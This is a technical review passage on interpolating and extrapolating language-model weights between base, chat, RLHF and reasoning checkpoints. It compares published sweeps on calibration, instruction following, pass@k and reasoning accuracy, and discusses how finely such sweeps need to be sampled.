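Wang's experiments avoid templates by measuring the loss on Wikipedia articles. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the loss fell steadily as all the transformer blocks moved together from the chat model to the base model in steps of a tenth. The total difference was only 0.04 to 0.09 nats per token, so no single step could have changed perplexity by more than about 9%. This makes it unlikely that the networks break down anywhere on the path. It is weaker evidence about Llama's jump in calibration, because the confidence of an answer to a multiple-choice question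 can change a lot while the average loss on Wikipedia hardly changes.

Wang reports one exception. For Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by 2.68 nats as the weights moved towards the base model, which would multiply perplexity by about 15. İrsoy and colleagues tested the same pair and found no sign of a barrier. The base model scored only 2.2 points below the chat model on few-shot tasks, and the merge at λ = 0.625 beat both. Wang seems to have moved only the blocks and kept the chat model's embedding and output layers. A mismatch between those layers and the base model's blocks is a more likely cause of the rise than a real barrier between the two releases.

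The distance between base and chat weights may also partly explain Llama's behaviour, but distance alone doesn't explain the differences between families. Wang measured the average difference between base and chat weights, relative to the size of the base weights, as 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.015 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-3B. A tenth of the path is therefore a longer step in Llama, yet the two Qwen models also lose around a quarter to a third of their IFEval advantage in a much shorter first step.

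### The comparison without the chat endpoint

The appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper gives the number of solved examples, the number format and the metric for each test, but not the chat template, the tokenizer or the stop tokens. It is therefore unclear whether the jump between λ = 0.9 and the chat model is real. The paper links to public code, and one check would be to run the chat weights through the merging software at λ = 1, which gives a file with the same weights as the official release. The jump would be real if this file scored like the chat model, but would come from differences in settings such as the chat template if it scored like the merge at λ = 0.9. Scores at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 would also help, since a real effect should shrink as λ gets closer to 1.

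Comparing only the merges avoids the doubtful endpoint. The table gives the shares at λ = 0.5 with the model at λ = 0.9 treated as the top of the path.

| Pair | Calibration recovered | IFEval retained | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

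All three Gemma models are now below 1, so their instruction following falls slightly faster than their calibration recovers. The favourable results for the two larger ones depended on the first tenth of the path, where calibration improved with almost no loss of instruction following, but that interval is in doubt. The two Qwen models look better than before because most of their IFEval loss came in the same interval. Qwen2.5-1.5B has too little IFEval advantage left at λ = 0.9 to calculate a meaningful share, and Llama-3.1-8B has no calibration gap left to recover.

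## Other weight paths: where change is gradual and where it is sudden

Hu and colleagues' sweeps have no points between λ = 0.9 and the chat model, where several scores change abruptly. Researchers have also averaged the weights of other pairs of models, and one sweep covers part of its path in steps of 0.01. These paths show how steep a change can be on a straight line between two sets of weights, but they don't connect a base model to its chat release, so only some of the findings apply to that case. In this section, λ is the share of the average that comes from the model with more training, and the model at λ = 0 usually follows instructions already.

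### Early and late checkpoints of one training run

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* covers a short path, from an early checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning to a late one. The researchers wanted models that solve more maths problems when they get several attempts. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k solutions is. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability ρ, then

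$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\rho)^k$$

Over ten passes of fine-tuning on 30,000 rephrased school and competition math problems, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B kept improving on pass@1, but their pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. On GSM8K, Gemma's later checkpoints increasingly repeated one solution to each problem, with the arithmetic steps in the same order.

Averaging the last checkpoint with the one from the end of the first pass largely solved this. Over a range of λ, the average had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. At λ = 0.5, both scores kept rising as the later checkpoint trained longer. When a vote or a reward model chose among many sampled solutions per problem, the averaged Gemma model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

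The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 reasoning traces and tested it on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest. Pass@k's improvement had slowed on this test, but pass@k had not fallen. Averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint still raised both scores.

Raising the sampling temperature did not have the same effect. To see why, compare two models with a pass@1 of 50%. One solves every problem half the time, and its pass@4 is 94%. The other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@4 is still 50%. The paper turns this into an upper bound, with averages taken over problems:

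$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - \Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}(\rho)\Bigr)^{k/2}$$

The bound falls if the average error rate rises or if success rates vary more between problems. Fine-tuning lowered the average error but pushed problems towards "always solved" or "never solved". A temperature of 1.5 reduced this variation but raised the average error again, whereas averaging the weights reduced both. An upper bound can't guarantee better scores, but the measured scores agree with it. No single Gemma checkpoint matched the final averaged model's pass@k on GSM8K at any temperature tested. Pass@1 still fell at high temperatures with min-p sampling.

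This seems to conflict with the tests on questions such as "Name a National Park", where a higher temperature with min-p did at least as well as a weight average. Answer length probably explains the difference. A park's name takes a few tokens, but a maths solution has many steps, and a high temperature makes an error more likely at each one.

The gain in pass@1 is unlikely to carry over to the base-to-chat path. Both checkpoints had learned to write solutions to these problems, so averaging them carried little risk of losing that ability. A base model is a much weaker solver, and in Hu and colleagues' sweeps, accuracy on hard MATH problems mostly falls as the weights move from the chat model back toward the base model. The experiment better supports averaging a chat model with one of its own earlier checkpoints, if the developer has released any.

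### Before and after RLHF

Averaging weights to undo part of RLHF is an older idea. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then used a reward model to tune it for helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse, while common-sense question answering improved and then declined. They then averaged the weights from before and after RLHF. At a given reward, the averaged models kept more of these skills than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes and LoRA.

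The lower endpoint of this interpolation was the instruction-tuned model, although Hu and colleagues describe it as the pretrained model. They correctly say that the study did not measure calibration or output diversity.

Lin and colleagues also averaged one third of the layers at a time. Averaging the first third improved both the reward and the skills, while the other thirds gave different trade-offs. They explain this with a simplified model in which averaging helps most when two tasks share a feature space but the two networks rely on different features, since different features are less likely to fail together. Early layers handle what most tasks need, such as the meanings of words. In the SLR experiments, however, restoring the early layers helped diversity the least and barely increased coverage. The layers that recover lost skills may therefore differ from those that recover lost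 diversity, although the two studies used different models and methods.

Choosing a separate ratio for each third gave a further gain, raising Zephyr-7B's AlpacaEval win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. The paper recommends an average ratio of 0.2, but it's unclear which model's share this is. In the printed formula it is the RLHF model's share, which would remove most of the tuning even though the paper claims to keep its benefits.

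*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) made weight averaging part of RLHF. They ran reinforcement learning several times on Gemma 7B from the same supervised checkpoint, merged the resulting models, and averaged the merged model back towards the checkpoint. Moving λ from 1 (the merged model) to 0 (the checkpoint) traces a curve of reward against KL divergence from the checkpoint, and this curve lies above the curves of ordinary training runs. The next round starts from a model in the middle of the curve.

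The theory of KL-regularised RLHF suggests why such a curve should be good. If training has found the best solution for a penalty β, the geometric mixture at λ is the best solution for β/λ, so no model can earn more reward at the same KL divergence. The earlier four-token example fits this setting, since its chat model raises the first token's probability and cuts the other three by the same factor. At λ = 0.5, the mixture keeps 67% of the reward gain with only 41% of the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model (0.27 nats against 0.66). The argument is only approximate for *WARP*, which averages weights and lets the reference model move during training.

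The same formula is less promising for diversity. Answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities at every λ, as the last three tokens do in the example, so mixing back towards the start would bring back lower-rated answers without adding variety among the best ones. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves a matching result for a simple choice among several equally good options and one bad one. If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their initial relative probabilities. Without the penalty, training eventually settles on a single good option, and moving back along the path could restore the variety lost this way. Olmo's Instruct model did lose variety among its correct answers, so its post-training as a whole didn't behave like the ideal solution with equal rewards for correct answers.

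*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also uses this averaging as one way to start each new round of RLHF, because continuing directly from the latest model can leave too little entropy for further improvement.

### From direct answers to reasoning

The clearest sudden change is on a path between two models that both follow instructions. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of Qwen3 models that answer directly with those of versions that write out long reasoning first. They used a 4B pair and a 30B pair. The reasoning model's share of the average is λ.

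These endpoints are far apart. The difference between their weights is 7.9% as long as the direct model's weight vector at 4B and 3.8% at 30B. For two successful merges of ordinary fine-tuned models, the figure was about 0.6%. On Wang's similar measure, Llama-3.1-8B's base and chat weights are farther apart than the 30B pair but closer than the 4B pair. Deleting a random half of the weight differences, with the usual rescaling, destroyed nearly all of the models' language ability, whereas Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the changes from supervised fine-tuning.

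Plain averages nevertheless worked along the whole path. Competition maths accuracy and answer length both rose slowly until about λ = 0.6, then quickly between 0.6 and 0.7. The averages at λ = 0.8 for the 4B pair and 0.7 for the 30B pair beat the reasoning model while using fewer tokens. GPQA scores changed little. Creative writing got worse at some values of λ, mainly because the models mixed the two answer formats.

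Lan and colleagues then retested the steep part, from λ = 0.60 to 0.70, in steps of 0.01, and ran each test 20 times. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a single attempt at each gives a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Running 20 attempts reduces this to about 2. The results for the 30B pair are below.

| Test, from easiest to hardest | Where accuracy mainly rises |
|---|---|
| AIME24 | λ = 0.60 to 0.63 |
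| AIME25 | λ = 0.61 to 0.65 |
| HMMT25 (a 2025 university-run tournament) | from about λ = 0.69 |

The 4B pair showed a similar order. For HMMT25, the rise starts so close to the end of the fine sweep that its width is unknown.

Lan and colleagues compare this to emergent abilities, which appear suddenly during training, and later for harder tasks. They hypothesize that averaging approximates the intermediate checkpoints from training the direct model into the reasoning model. This would also explain why some averages beat the reasoning model. If accuracy had stopped improving partway through training while the answers kept getting longer, averaging would take the model back to about that point.

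They admit that the hypothesis has no rigorous mathematical basis and that Qwen's developers did not produce the reasoning model this way. There is also no general reason to expect a straight line between two models to pass near the checkpoints between them, as the Olmo stages illustrated. The order in which the model starts solving the tests can be explained without the hypothesis. Harder problems take longer chains of correct steps, so a model whose reasoning improves smoothly would start solving them later.

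The three tests in the table change at different values of λ. This is evidence against an abrupt change in the network itself, which should affect all three tests at the same λ. One would expect separate thresholds if the underlying probabilities change more smoothly than the scores. In Hu and colleagues' sweeps, however, calibration on several tests and the ToxiGen score all change abruptly between λ = 0.9 and 1. A change of test settings would explain that coincidence better than separate thresholds would.

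For the base-to-chat path, the result shows that written answers can improve steeply even when all the averaged models work. It is much weaker evidence about calibration on MMLU-Pro, where the model writes nothing and so can't benefit from starting to reason.

### Beyond λ = 1

Hu and colleagues extend the path past the chat model, up to λ = 2, with exaggerated versions of Gemma-3-12B. Confidence in the table is again accuracy plus ECE.

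| λ | IFEval, % | MATH, % | MMLU-Pro accuracy, % | MMLU-Pro ECE | MMLU-Pro confidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 93 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 0.548 | 93 |
| 1.4 | 64.5 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 0.591 | 92 |
| 1.6 | 50.5 | 21.4 | 26.0 | 0.624 | 88 |
| 1.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 0.670 | 85 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0.672 | 79 |

The decline is more gradual than the "performance cliff" they describe. The largest drop over a single tenth of the path is 13 points on both IFEval and MATH, about a fifth of the total drop on each.

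Beyond the chat model, ECE rises because accuracy falls more than confidence, whereas below λ = 1 it rises because confidence rises. Accuracy falls by 28 points, almost to the 10% that guessing would give, while confidence falls by 14. Geometric mixing predicts that confidence would rise instead. In the four-token example, the top token's probability would go from 94% at λ = 1 to 99.7% at λ = 2. The linear approximation clearly fails this far outside the endpoints, however well it works between them.

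Exaggeration isn't always harmful. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, scaled up a much smaller change. Qwen3-8B has a mode in which it reasons at length and another in which the chat template makes it skip the reasoning. They trained it on maths problems in the second mode, using reinforcement learning, and multiplied the resulting weight change ΔW by a factor c:

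$$\theta(c) = \theta_{\text{original}} + c\,\Delta W$$

Here c is the equivalent of λ, with the original Qwen3-8B at 0 and the newly trained model at 1. The researchers tested the weight changes from 15 and 67 training steps on 90 AIME problems, with two attempts at each problem and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer. The last column shows how far the model's internal activations have moved from the non-reasoning mode (0) towards the reasoning mode (1).

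| Training steps | c | Accuracy, % | Answers finished, % | Activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 19 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 31 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 15 | 5 | 66 | 91 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 7 | 68 | 68 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 12 | 40 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 67 | 1 | 43 | 100 | 0.55 |
| 67 | 2 | 69 | 90 | 0.98 |
| 67 | 3 | 72 | 82 | 1.25 |
| 67 | 5 | 42 | 34 | 1.55 |

Multiplying the first change by seven more than tripled accuracy without further training, but accuracy never passed the 74% that the original model reaches in its reasoning mode. The researchers conclude that training had mostly reactivated reasoning the model already had, and that scaling the change reactivated more of it. In a separate test on the 67-step model, they took the small part of its activations that best separates the two modes and reset it to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain from training. Accuracy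 falls at the largest factors partly because the answers grow so long that they hit the token limit. Accuracy at the best factors is somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose those factors using the same 90 problems on which they measured it.

Gemma got worse at c = 1.1 while Qwen3 was still improving at c = 5, probably because Qwen3's training ended when moving the weights much further in the same direction would still have helped. Gemma's full post-training had already moved the weights about as far as was useful for IFEval. The chat model, at λ = 1, is where the developer stopped training, so there is no general reason for a score to peak there. The comparison is limited because Zhu, Liu and colleagues scaled one narrow stage of training and did not measure calibration.

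Their results also show that λ is a poor measure for comparing paths. The 15-step change at c = 7 and the 67-step change at c = 2 give nearly the same accuracy and activation shift, although the first moves the weights almost twice as far. Moving a tenth of the way along the path could likewise change Llama's behaviour a lot and Gemma's only a little. Sweeps would be easier to compare if they were plotted against the KL divergence from the base model, much as *WARP* plots its results against the KL divergence from its own starting point.

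Within one path, the activations changed much more evenly than the scores. For the 15-step change, the activation shift grew roughly in proportion to c up to c = 7. Accuracy hardly changed between c = 1.77 and c = 2.5, then rose 21 points by c = 3.7. The scaled models also showed nearly the same relation between accuracy and answer length as the training checkpoints, up to c = 5 for the 15-step change and c = 2 for the 67-step one. This gives some support to Lan and colleagues' idea that moving along a line resembles training, at least for a short distance beyond a small update.

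### Steep slopes and jumps

Apart from rounding, every probability a network computes is a continuous function of its weights. So with a fixed prompt and fixed settings, the expected score of sampled answers of limited length changes continuously with λ. The score can jump only if something such as greedy decoding turns a tiny difference in probability into a different result, or if the test itself changes. In most sweeps, it is more useful to measure how narrow the steep part of the curve is than to look for a jump.

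Sweeps in steps of 0.1 or 0.125 can't distinguish a jump from a rise over a short stretch of the path. If a score is flat except for a rise within a stretch of width w, and that stretch falls between two neighbouring points of the sweep, the results are identical for w = 0.09, w = 0.01 and w = 0. On the 30B reasoning path, for example, the main rise on AIME25 takes about four steps of 0.01. In steps of 0.1, the whole rise would fall between λ = 0.6 and 0.7 and could pass for a jump. In steps of 0.125, the point at λ = 0.625 would fall inside the rise and divide it between two intervals, which would make the same curve look more gradual.

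In the base-to-chat sweeps, "sudden" therefore means only that most of a change happens within one such step. The published points would be the same whether Llama-3.1-8B's calibration recovered evenly between λ = 1 and 0.9 or almost entirely within the first hundredth.

A few more models would show whether the change is sudden or spread over the interval. One can test the middle of the steepest interval, keep whichever half contains more of the change, and repeat. Four extra models narrow an interval of 0.1 to about 0.006, while an even sweep in steps of 0.01 needs nine. If the change is spread over the interval, the first halving shows it, because each half contains about the same amount. Llama's drop on IFEval is many times the standard error of one run, so noise isn't a serious obstacle for a drop that large.

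Rounding becomes a problem at very small steps. If fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.002, a step of 0.01 along the path moves it by 0.00002, less than a tenth of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values near 0.05. Most such weights would not change from one model to the next, so a very fine sweep should store and run the averaged models in 32-bit precision.
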